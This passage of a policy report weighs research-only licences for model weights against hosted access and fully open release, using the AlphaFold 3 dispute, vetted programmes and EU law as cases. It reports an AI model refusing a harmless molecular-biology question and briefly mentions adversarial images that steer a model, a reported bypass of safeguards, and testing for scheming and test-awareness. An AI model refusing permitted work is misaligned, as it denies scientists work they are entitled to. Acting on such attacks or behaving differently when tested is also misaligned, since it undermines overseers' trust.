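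Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models, or to the data needed to train them for dangerous tasks. Restricted access might work better for such data than it has for language models. Perhaps a few dozen laboratories need a particular set of dangerous sequences, so a developer or an institute could check each laboratory properly, and a leak would be much less likely than with thousands of recipients. Restricting access can work only for data that isn't already public.

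### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. It based its safety case on marginal risk, that is, whether the release would add material risk beyond that of open-weight models people could already download. It also considered whether features such as easy customisation, or the ability to handle images and sound, would make existing harmful abilities easier to use.

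The company's own tests of Inkling covered weapons, hacking and other misuse, including tasks in which the model could use tools. One set of tests paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Four outside organisations then tested the model before release.

| Tester | What it looked for |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including self-harm and child safety |
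| FAR.AI | Help with weapons and cyberattacks |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the weapons and hacking tests on them. This was the most relevant part of the assessment, because a criminal would use the model without its refusals. The altered versions gave no more help than existing open-weight models did. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk, and noted that models at least as strong in these fields were already available.

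That is a reasonable argument for a model that is not at the frontier. But the published account gives conclusions without scores, so outsiders have to trust the company's view of what counts as "material". Tests before release can also miss later dangers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that people may fine-tune a model after release and that some models can distinguish a test from real use. It recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

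Another weakness of the comparison is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If every new model were 2% more capable than the best one available, no developer would see much marginal risk in its own release, but after 20 releases the best model would be about 49% more capable than the original. Developers could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the open-weight models available on a particular date.

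Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier. It proposes starting with a limited group of users on its own servers and widening access in stages, only when the evidence supports it. Its suggested measures include letting vetted safety researchers examine a model's internals. Research-only release offers much the same access, but Thinking Machines would use that access to help decide whether to release the weights to the public at all.

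## What scientists gain and lose

Supporters of research-only release argue that scientists need a model's weights, and that developers can share them under a licence without giving competitors a finished product. Published research backs the first claim well. The second depends on who counts as a scientist and what the research produces. Much of the evidence comes from biology, where Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, its model of how proteins and other molecules fit together, under strict academic terms in 2024.

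### Research that needs the weights

Anyone can test a hosted model by sending it prompts and studying the replies. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collects examples of work that needs more than this.

Researchers have to examine a model's internals to find out why it behaves as it does. A group in Singapore looked for the layers that make Llama 2 and Mistral's models refuse dangerous requests, then edited those layers. The edited models were harder to trick and still answered harmless prompts normally. Other researchers used a model's internal calculations to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time. Developers need to know about such weaknesses before they let a model process other people's pictures.

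Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model but give them little control over the process. When CSET examined OpenAI's service, it accepted 512 megabytes of training data and a handful of settings. Customers could see a few measures of progress but not what had changed inside the model, and they couldn't try their own training methods. Stanford researchers invented one such method in 2021, called prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a task while leaving most of its weights unchanged. They tested it on GPT-2, and other papers have since cited their work more than 4,000 times.

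Exact replication also requires a fixed copy of the model, because developers update and retire hosted models. Before GPT-4 had an API, one team tested how well it and ChatGPT could help professional mathematicians. The researchers had to use the website, where they couldn't tell which version was answering or control how random its answers were, so nobody could repeat the experiment exactly.

Having a model's weights also lets researchers work on data that they can't send to another company. SkinGPT-4, for example, combines an open language model with an image model, and was trained on doctors' notes and pictures of skin diseases. A hospital can run such a system on its own machines without sending patients' photographs elsewhere.

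### How CSET counted the uses

Miller and colleagues chose eight popular, high-performing families of open-weight language models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Llama 3 in 2024. They searched a database of more than 260 million scholarly works for papers that named one of these models in the title or abstract. They then reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family, 557 in total, including some duplicates.

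They dropped papers that only mentioned a model or only sent it prompts. In the rest, they looked for a passage showing that the work needed the weights because a hosted model, judged by what OpenAI's fine-tuning service allowed, would not have been enough. That left 258 papers, or 242 without duplicates. The table shows what researchers did in them. The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers fall into more than one category.

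| Use | Share of papers | Possible with a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | In a limited form |
| Examining internals | 27% | In a limited form |
| Compressing the model so that it runs on less hardware | 27% | No |
| Other changes, such as handling longer texts | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining, or further general training on a large body of text | 8% | No |
| Combining models or parts of models | 8% | No |
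| Testing performance on particular hardware | 1% | No |

Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models and found 137 that used them. In 129 of these, researchers prompted GPT-4 or Claude 3 without fine-tuning either model. In the other eight, researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3. The team found these eight only by looking specifically for fine-tuning.

The study makes a convincing case that weights permit more kinds of research. It can't show what share of all research needs them, because the team removed papers that only prompted open models. A scientist testing how well a model answers medical questions may need only an API, and may get a better model that way. The sample also favours highly cited papers in English and leaves out work that companies never publish. It ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover most of the Chinese models that now lead the open-weight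 rankings.

### What this implies for research-only terms

CSET measured the value of access to model weights, not the value of any licence. About two-thirds of the 258 papers concerned Llama 2, Llama 3 or Mistral's models, whose licences mostly allowed use by most businesses. The results therefore show what scientists do when they have weights and few restrictions. A research-only licence would preserve some kinds of this work better than others.

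Research that produces a finding or a method would lose least under research-only licences. In 2022, university researchers used GPT-2 to test a new method that lets models process long texts with less memory and computing power. At least seven other papers in CSET's sample used the technique. If GPT-2 had carried a research-only licence, the researchers could still have done the experiment, and companies could still have applied the idea to their own models. Licences like those for OPT and Mistral's research models cover the weights, modified versions and outputs, but not the ideas in a paper.

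Scientists whose work produces a model would lose more under a research-only licence. NVIDIA researchers compressed a Mistral model from 12 billion parameters to 8 billion and released the result for others to build on. If the original had been licensed only for research, the same restriction would have applied to everyone who used the compressed model. Fine-tuning and compression, two of the most common uses in the table, both tend to produce models that other people might want to use.

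The effect of a research-only licence also depends on where scientists work. Nearly 90% of the papers had authors at academic institutions, about half had authors at companies, and about 35% had both. OPT's licence would have covered company scientists with no commercial aim. Mistral's Research License, which excludes a company employee's daily tasks, would have been an obstacle for as many as half of the papers. The real number would be lower, because some companies were studying their own models and others could have bought permission. But a university group working with a company laboratory would have had to negotiate first or find another model.

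### AlphaFold 3 without its code

AlphaFold 3 is a case in which researchers first had no weights, then restricted weights, and then open substitutes. A protein is a chain of building blocks that folds into a complicated shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. DeepMind's earlier model, AlphaFold 2, predicted these shapes accurately enough to win two of its creators a share of a Nobel Prize. DeepMind let people download the model's code and weights, which other scientists adapted to design new proteins and study how proteins join together. AlphaFold 3 also predicted how proteins fit with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs.

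*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 with pseudocode, a written outline of the program, instead of working code. Scientists could use the model only through DeepMind's website, and only for non-commercial work. The site allowed ten predictions a day and accepted only a fixed list of small molecules. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, researchers couldn't enter a drug of their own, while DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the model to design drugs with pharmaceutical partners.

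*AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter of protest by Wankowicz, Beltrao and eight colleagues, had been endorsed by 48 other scientists by 11 May. The ten scientists objected that nobody outside DeepMind could test one of the AlphaFold 3 paper's central claims, about new drug-like molecules, and that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but complained that DeepMind had received the prestige of a scientific publication for what amounted to a company announcement.

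*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code, and mentioned biosecurity as one factor it considers. DeepMind's own explanation was commercial. According to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, the company first said that a website struck the right balance between giving researchers access and protecting its commercial interests. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* notes that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as its reason. The restriction is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the company thought the model was.

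The website allowed some independent testing. In *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, Elofsson, who had endorsed the protest letter, assessed the model in that year's round of a long-running competition to predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. At ten predictions a day, a few dozen are feasible, but 10,000 would take one account more than two and a half years.

### The weights on request

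DeepMind gave way quickly and promised to release the code within six months. On 11 November 2024, The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reported that the code and weights had been released. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only scientists at non-commercial organisations could get the weights, and they had to apply. DeepMind has since relaxed the terms for the code, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* code page now lists under the permissive Apache licence. The released code is only for running the model, not training it, and the weights are still restricted.

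Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form sets out the main conditions:

- Applicants must name a university, non-profit, government body or other non-commercial organisation and give its web address. Google decides at its sole discretion, and aims to reply in two or three working days.
- Nobody may use the weights or the predictions in connection with commercial activities, including research on behalf of a company.
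- Scientists may publish and adapt predictions, but must pass on the terms with them.
- Nobody may use predictions to train a similar model.
- Users may not share the weights outside their organisation. Each file carries an identifier that links it to the application.

The identifier could help Google trace a leak. The terms also create work for universities. Boston University tells its scientists that each person who runs AlphaFold 3 on its shared computers must apply for and keep a personal copy of the weights, and that its staff can't intervene if Google refuses an application.

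The limits on predictions caused confusion too. Seven weeks after the release, the user SuhasSrinivasan (2024) asked in *Do the terms of the open-source version allow use with automated systems?* whether scientists could put AlphaFold 3's structures into docking software, which tests how a small molecule might fit into a protein. SuhasSrinivasan had read the website's terms as forbidding this. Docking is one of the most obvious uses for a predicted structure, so a cautious laboratory would want an answer before starting.

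The weights have let academics who accept these conditions scrutinise the model closely. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, ran AlphaFold 3 nearly 21,000 times to test whether its answers depend on the computer it runs on. The model produces several candidate structures for each input and ranks them. On 300 predictions, switching between two generations of Google's processors changed the top-ranked candidate 18% of the time, even with the same weights, inputs and random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices).

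Changing the type of processor had a small practical effect on AlphaFold 3's predictions. The top candidate changed from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, in under 4% of predictions, compared with about 10% when a new random seed was chosen. But AlphaFold 3's documentation has no warning that the processor can change the answer, and a scientist who could use only the website would have had no way to discover it. A research-only licence suits this sort of research well, because Pazienza, at a university in Rome, needed the weights but not the right to sell anything.

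The licence serves other research less well. *Blitz* (2026) describes a method for speeding up AlphaFold 3 and an open rival, Boltz-2. Its team did the AlphaFold 3 experiments under the academic terms and will not distribute the faster weights. People who want the faster AlphaFold 3 must get authorised weights from Google themselves. The Boltz-2 experiments produced similar knowledge, and the team said it would release that faster model openly for others to download.

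### The open reproductions

Other groups had started rebuilding AlphaFold 3 well before DeepMind released the weights. The best documented effort is Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which appeared in the same month as the weights. The team built it because models like AlphaFold 3 were available only for academic research, according to the MIT News article *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*.

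In *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025) report that they started from the description in the AlphaFold 3 paper's supplement. The work took months, as predicted in the protest letter, but the description was sufficient. They trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a collection anyone may use, and on about 270,000 predicted structures from OpenFold, an earlier open project. They then released the weights, data and code, including the training code, under the MIT licence, so companies could use all of it.

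Boltz-1 performed almost as well overall as AlphaFold 3 in tests on 541 recent structures and 66 from an earlier competition. AlphaFold 3 was slightly better, probably because its developers had more training data for DNA and RNA. A modified version of Boltz-1, Boltz-1x, passed the team's checks for physically impossible predictions, such as overlapping molecules, 97% of the time, against about 58% for AlphaFold 3.

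| Model | Developer | Released | Terms | Compared with AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | 2024 | Restricted at first, later permissive | About equal on most tests |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | MIT licence | About equal |
| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025; version 1 in February 2026 | Apache for version 1 | Version 1 reportedly better |
| Boltz-2 | MIT and partners | 2025 | Permissive | Reviews disagree |
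| OpenFold3 | OpenFold Consortium | Preview in October 2025 | Apache | Competitive on most tests |

*Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) is the source for Protenix's dates and its reported lead. The OpenFold Consortium, which includes companies and universities, built OpenFold3 with Martin Steinegger's laboratory in Seoul. Steinegger had endorsed the 2024 letter. In March 2026 the consortium also published the training data so that others could retrain the model from scratch. OpenFold3's developers still list full equality with AlphaFold 3 as a goal. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* describes a sixth model, RosettaFold-3, which was also released with its data, code and weights.

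For most purposes, the restriction on AlphaFold 3 lasted about six months. A company that wanted to predict how a drug binds to a protein could use a comparable free model by the end of 2024. The main exception was antibodies, which are the basis of many modern medicines. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* cites a test in which AlphaFold 3 succeeded in 47.9% of cases at predicting how an antibody attaches to its target, well ahead of its rivals.

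Sources disagree about whether AlphaFold 3 still has that lead. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* reports that Boltz-2 outperforms AlphaFold 3, particularly on antibodies. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*, from July 2026, finds Boltz-2 slightly less accurate overall. The ranking probably depends on which structures the testers chose. Either way, companies developing antibodies had to wait longer for an equivalent to AlphaFold 3 than companies developing conventional drugs.

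Reproduction also took money and time. Wohlwend and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 3 took about four times as much computing power as training their own model, Boltz-1. If Chai-1, Protenix, OpenFold3 and RosettaFold-3 each needed as much as Boltz-1, the five groups together used more than DeepMind did. Meta had argued in 2022 that sharing OPT-175B would spare other groups this kind of repeated training. The new models did come with training code and improvements that DeepMind's release lacked, but skilled researchers spent months repeating work that DeepMind had already done.

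### Who does not count as a researcher

Most of the groups that the terms exclude do research by any ordinary definition. Google DeepMind's later model AlphaGenome, which predicts how stretches of DNA regulate genes, has slightly different conditions. The *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) bar companies from using the weights "even if conducting non-commercial work", with an exception for journalism. They are looser about sharing, because a university may pass copies to other non-commercial organisations.

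| User | AlphaFold 3 weights | AlphaGenome weights |
|---|---|---|
| Company scientist doing basic research | No | No |
| University laboratory working for a company | No | No |
| University spin-out | No | No |
| Non-profit hospital | Research, but not patient care | Research, but not patient care |
| Independent researcher | No, since applicants need an organisation | Unclear |

A research-only licence can stop a spin-out from using results its founder obtained before the company existed. Suppose a university biologist uses AlphaFold 3 to find a pocket in a bacterial protein where a drug might bind, publishes the result and then founds a company to develop the drug. The licence allows the publication but bars the company from using the prediction. The founder can now repeat the work with Boltz-1 or Protenix at little cost, but that wasn't possible in the summer of 2024, and it still wouldn't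 be for a model that nobody has reproduced.

The line between research and care makes more sense for hospitals than it does in MiniMax's licence. DeepMind warns that neither model has been approved for clinical use, and a wrong prediction about a patient's DNA could lead to the wrong treatment. The restriction on clinical use protects patients and would be reasonable even in a licence that allowed commercial use. A hospital that wanted to turn its research into a diagnostic test would need both clinical approval and different licence terms.

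AlphaGenome's terms contradict themselves about independent researchers. One clause allows individuals to use the model non-commercially, while another makes every user confirm that they are acting for an organisation. A retired geneticist or a skilled amateur can't tell which clause would prevail. Because of American sanctions law, the terms also exclude anyone who lives in a country under American embargo, so a university biologist in Iran may not use the model for any purpose.

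A research licence can also exclude some university staff. Many universities have a central facility that runs expensive equipment or software for other laboratories. Under InstaDeep's licence, providing a model's outputs as a service does not count as a non-commercial purpose. Read literally, this stops such a facility from running InstaDeep's models for biologists at its own university, even free of charge.

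### Whether the alternative was no release

Developers can reply that restricted weights are better than none. Some of MiniMax's staff opposed releasing M2.7 at all, and a reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report argued that Google "could have very easily kept everything secret". The Fraser Lab, whose head, James Fraser, co-wrote the protest letter, said it was a "canard" that companies won't publish unless journals let them follow different rules. The lab was talking about papers, though, and a company might publish a paper for prestige but still refuse to release the weights.

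DeepMind's record supports both sides. The company at first withheld AlphaFold 3's weights, and it had a clear commercial reason, since Isomorphic Labs was using the model to design drugs. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports that the decision to give AlphaFold away had caused friction inside Google, where it brought prestige but little direct revenue. An unrestricted release was probably never likely in 2024. But after the protest, DeepMind went from offering access through a website to giving academics the weights within six months, and it later freed the code.

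If DeepMind had kept the AlphaFold 3 weights, the reproduction Boltz-1 would still have appeared in November 2024, because its developers worked from the published description. But academics could not have studied AlphaFold 3 itself, as Pazienza did, and for a while they would have lacked its advantage on antibodies. They would have lost much more if DeepMind had also kept the method secret. By August 2026 DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, and John Moult, a biologist who co-founded the prediction competition, told Scientific American that this would do little harm because other people were now doing the work.

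Large language models are harder to reproduce than AlphaFold 3. Boltz-1's developers had public data and needed a fraction of AlphaFold 3's computing power, but few universities could afford to train a leading language model even with full instructions. If a language model's developer withholds the weights, scientists may have to wait for another company to release a similar model. As of late 2026, the wait is usually months, but it depends on commercial decisions that scientists don't control.

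Whether scientists should accept restrictive terms depends on what they expect the developer to do if they refuse. Suppose, to use invented values, that an open release would be worth 100 to science, a research-only release 70, and hosted access alone, the fallback if negotiations fail, 20. Holding out for an open release is worthwhile only if the developer is more than 62.5% likely to agree. If others will soon reproduce the model, raising the value of the fallback to 50, the threshold drops to 40%. This illustrates why biologists risked less by pressing DeepMind than most language researchers would by pressing a developer whose model they cannot rebuild.

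## How hosted access and fully open release compare

A scientist who can't download a model's weights can often still use the model on the developer's servers. In 2026 the largest American developers expanded this hosted access by offering special versions of their models to vetted professionals and free accounts to academics. Meanwhile, a few institutes published everything needed to study how their models were trained. The case for a research-only licence depends on what these alternatives already offer.

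### How a hosted model works

A user's program sends a prompt to the developer's server with a key that identifies the account. Software on the server, often a small model called a classifier, checks the prompt for forbidden subjects. If the prompt passes, the main model writes a reply. A classifier may also check the reply before the user sees it. The developer can store the prompt and reply and look for patterns across many requests.

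Hosting also lets a developer offer the same weights with different limits. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public can use Fable, whose safeguards block or limit risky work in computer security and biology, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a general test of scientific research tasks, so the safeguards barely reduce performance in most sciences. A developer can't enforce different limits for different users once they have downloaded the model.

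Hosted fine-tuning works similarly. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a separate version of the model on its own machines. The customer can then send prompts to the new version but can't download it. This suits a hospital that wants letters in its own style, but not someone inventing a new training method, who would need more than the handful of settings CSET found in OpenAI's service. Anthropic has offered fine-tuning only as a preview on Amazon's Bedrock service, not through its own API.

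A developer could also let vetted researchers study a hosted model's internals. The researcher would write a short program to record or change the numbers that pass between the model's layers, and the server would run it and return the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American project led from Northeastern University, offers this kind of access to large open-weight models for researchers who lack the hardware to run them.

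The developer of a secret model would also need staff to review each program and limit how much numerical detail left the server, because enough of it could help someone copy parts of the model. The Singapore group that edited the layers behind refusals could have done its experiment under this supervision, but it couldn't have shared the edited model. This kind of access is still rare for closed models. Anthropic, for example, has reserved non-standard access for a very small number of partners who test models before release.

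### Vetted access in 2026

Vetted access gives approved users abilities that the developer withholds from the public. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview this way on 7 April 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first users were 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source programs, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them.

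The model had already found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. Defenders therefore had months to use a model whose weights would have been just as useful to attackers.

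At first, Anthropic itself chose which defenders got access, and it could easily have overlooked someone single-handedly maintaining a small but widely used program. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February and was meant to reach many more people.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set a goal of giving access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Users proved their identity, partly through automated checks, and could provide more evidence to reach higher tiers. The highest tiers gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer security tasks and could analyse a program without its source code. OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

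OpenAI's approach is fairer to small teams, but it requires monitoring how people use the models as well as checking who they are. OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers whose prompts it doesn't store, or who reach its models through another company's platform. Anthropic also requires Mythos users to let it keep their data for 30 days by default, with exceptions for some security customers. A hospital might not accept that for patients' records.

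Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. In October, it opened applications for security teams to get one of three tiers of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1 (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic's public models still block most security work.

OpenAI also runs a vetted programme for biologists. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a model for biology and drug discovery in April, and the company made it available to eligible organisations worldwide in September. On 15 October, its *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for university laboratories.

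| Programme | Who can apply | What approval adds | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security teams | Less blocking, and access to Mythos | 30-day data storage by default |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals, and specialised models at the highest tiers | Possibly no access where OpenAI can't see the use |
| OpenAI's Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind | No API access |

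The academic plan has some of the same gaps as a research-only licence. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* limits the plan to American universities, and the head of each laboratory has to apply for separate approval. The plan has no API, so members can use the model in OpenAI's own products but can't call it from their own software, which makes it awkward to test thousands of prompts systematically.

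GPT-Rosalind's terms are much more permissive for companies than AlphaFold 3's. A drug company may use the model for internal research and can apply for API access, which the academic plan does not include, but it may not build the model into a product for customers. OpenAI can admit companies because it charges them and can monitor how they use the model. A developer who gives away weights can do neither, which helps to explain why research-only licences exclude companies altogether.

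### Free accounts for scientists

Most scientists want a good model to write code, check a proof or search the literature, and don't need to study its internals. Developers now give many of these scientists free or cheap access.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) promised 100,000 researchers free use of its leading models by the end of 2027. Applicants had to work at selected universities with high research activity, and could bring up to four colleagues. By 10 August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 people, for the first 10,000 places, so it held a lottery. If all 65,000 were eligible, about 15% of them got a place.

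OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the overall target to 200,000 in November. It offered 50,000 new grants, each covering a researcher and up to two collaborators, to the first eligible applicants. This is simpler than a lottery, but it favours people who hear early and have time to apply that day.

Anthropic's offer is smaller but admits non-profit institutes as well as universities. It opened 10,000 places for a year. Standard accounts are free, and larger ones cost $15 a month. The head of a research group has to verify the group. Any researcher can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits for a project. When Anthropic announced the offer, biologists and chemists had to use its Opus models, because Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic has since opened a separate verification programme for life scientists.

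Even at full price, hosted access is often cheaper than running a large model on one's own hardware. Developers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. An analysis with 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens would have cost $500 at the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview, and costs $160 at the starting price of Mythos 5.2. Eight H100 processors cost $200,000 before electricity and staff, which would pay for 1,250 such analyses at the lower price. A laboratory that runs models day and night might still save money by owning the hardware.

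These offers are much less useful to people who study AI models themselves. A free account doesn't let them see how a model reached its answer. It also lasts only as long as the developer wants to pay for it, so it could easily end before a student finishes a four-year doctorate.

### Refusals, retirement and withdrawal

Biologists complain that hosted models refuse harmless questions. For bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models about a method for breaking open human cells in patients' samples to make microbes easier to detect. Quick, a molecular biologist, wrote the question and marked the answers.

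Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered and scored 75%. Four Chinese open-weight models also answered, and the two best, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85% at their highest effort settings. Each answer from an open-weight model cost less than $1. The biologists used these models through a service that passes requests to hosts, so they didn't need their own hardware.

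The scores come from one question and one marker, so they are weak evidence of which model is best. The refusal is more informative because it shows that an update can remove something a scientist relied on. Anthropic accepts that its safeguards are sometimes overcautious, and a verified biologist can now apply for access with fewer restrictions. But the application takes time, and students or amateurs may not qualify.

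Hosted models can also disappear within a year or two. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 on 9 June, about two months after the preview's launch. LLM Reference's *Claude Mythos Preview* appears to give 2 April 2027 as the date Microsoft's platform will stop offering the older model. If a security researcher tested it in April 2026 and published a paper a year later, readers could not repeat the experiment there. Fine-tuned versions usually become unavailable too, because they run on the same base model.

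Governments can also cut off a hosted model with little warning. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

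The government hasn't published the order or its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said officials believed someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and said it revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Outsiders can't tell whether the government knew of something worse. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

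On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the department lifted the controls on both models four days later. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models, and report malicious activity. The department can restore the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

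Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks. Researchers using it for experiments, in the United States or abroad, would have had to stop or switch to another model. Those with downloaded weights could have kept working regardless of what the US government ordered. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI.

The ability to shut off access is also the best argument for hosting. If the fault in Fable's safeguards had been serious, the shutdown would within hours have stopped people from exploiting it. Nobody could have shut down a model whose weights were already on thousands of computers.

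### Fully open projects

People who download only a finished model can examine what it learned, but they need the training data and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) to study how it learned. If a model can do arithmetic at one checkpoint but not at an earlier one, a researcher can look at the data used to train it in between. The researcher can also restart training from the earlier checkpoint with changed data and see whether the ability still appears.

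On 30 November, Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five small models it designed for this kind of experiment. The models have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters and share one design and training recipe. Ai2 published their checkpoints, code, logs and test results. At 16 bits per parameter, even the largest takes up about 5.4 gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary graphics card.

Earlier releases from Ai2 have helped outsiders find unintended behaviour in models, gaps in their medical knowledge, and human-written text that they reuse. Reused text is particularly difficult to find without the training data, because researchers need to compare the model's output with it. A research-only licence could cover data and checkpoints too, but developers who choose one usually publish much less.

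Fully open models can also be large. *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, describes the six K2 Horizon models that the research institute IFM released on 3 September. The smallest is for devices such as smartwatches, and the largest has 375 billion parameters. IFM published the weights, data, code and checkpoints. Its founder, Eric Xing, said the release should show policymakers that models can be both open and competitive.

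Few universities could retrain the largest K2 Horizon model. Its weights take up about 750 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which exceeds the combined memory of eight H100 processors, and training needs far more hardware than running the model. Outsiders can still use the published recipe to check how IFM built the model, and they can repeat parts of the work on the smaller models.

Both projects depend on a backer that doesn't need to earn back the cost by selling the model. Ai2 is a non-profit, and K2 Horizon is part of the United Arab Emirates' effort to become a centre for AI. A company like Mistral may be unable to follow their example without losing its main source of income.

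### How European law treats the options

The EU's AI Act places lighter duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, if the models are free and open-source. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's structure and use. The licence must let people use, modify and share the model freely.

A research-only licence doesn't meet this test, because the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 list research-only and non-commercial restrictions among the terms that disqualify a model. They also list terms that require a separate commercial licence for particular uses, so Mistral's hosting clause for Large 4 probably fails too. The guidelines leave some room for narrow restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, which may help a developer whose licence bans particular harmful uses.

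| Developer's duty | Hosted or research-only model | Free and open-source model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |

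All five duties apply to every model that the law classes as posing systemic risk, however open it is. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. For all models in this class, the law also requires testing for serious risks and reporting incidents.

These rules usually don't apply to small models. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 calculations to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A common estimate of the number of calculations is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, that gives about 4 × 10^22, which is below the threshold. Models that only predict protein structures probably fall outside the category.

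Under a separate exclusion, the AI Act doesn't apply at all to models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The test is the model's purpose, so a research-only licence is evidence for the exclusion but doesn't guarantee it. Meta could have made a reasonable case for OPT-175B, which it considered unfit for commercial use. Mistral and MiniMax would struggle to do so, because they sell commercial permission for the same weights that they give to researchers.

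The duties apply when someone places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A university can also argue that giving weights to other scientists isn't commercial. A company can't argue this as easily, because under the law supply can be commercial even when it is free.

The law therefore gives a company some reason to prefer an open licence to a research-only one, if its model is large enough to be covered and doesn't pose systemic risk. The benefit is modest, because a competent developer will have most of the documents anyway.

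### How American law treats them

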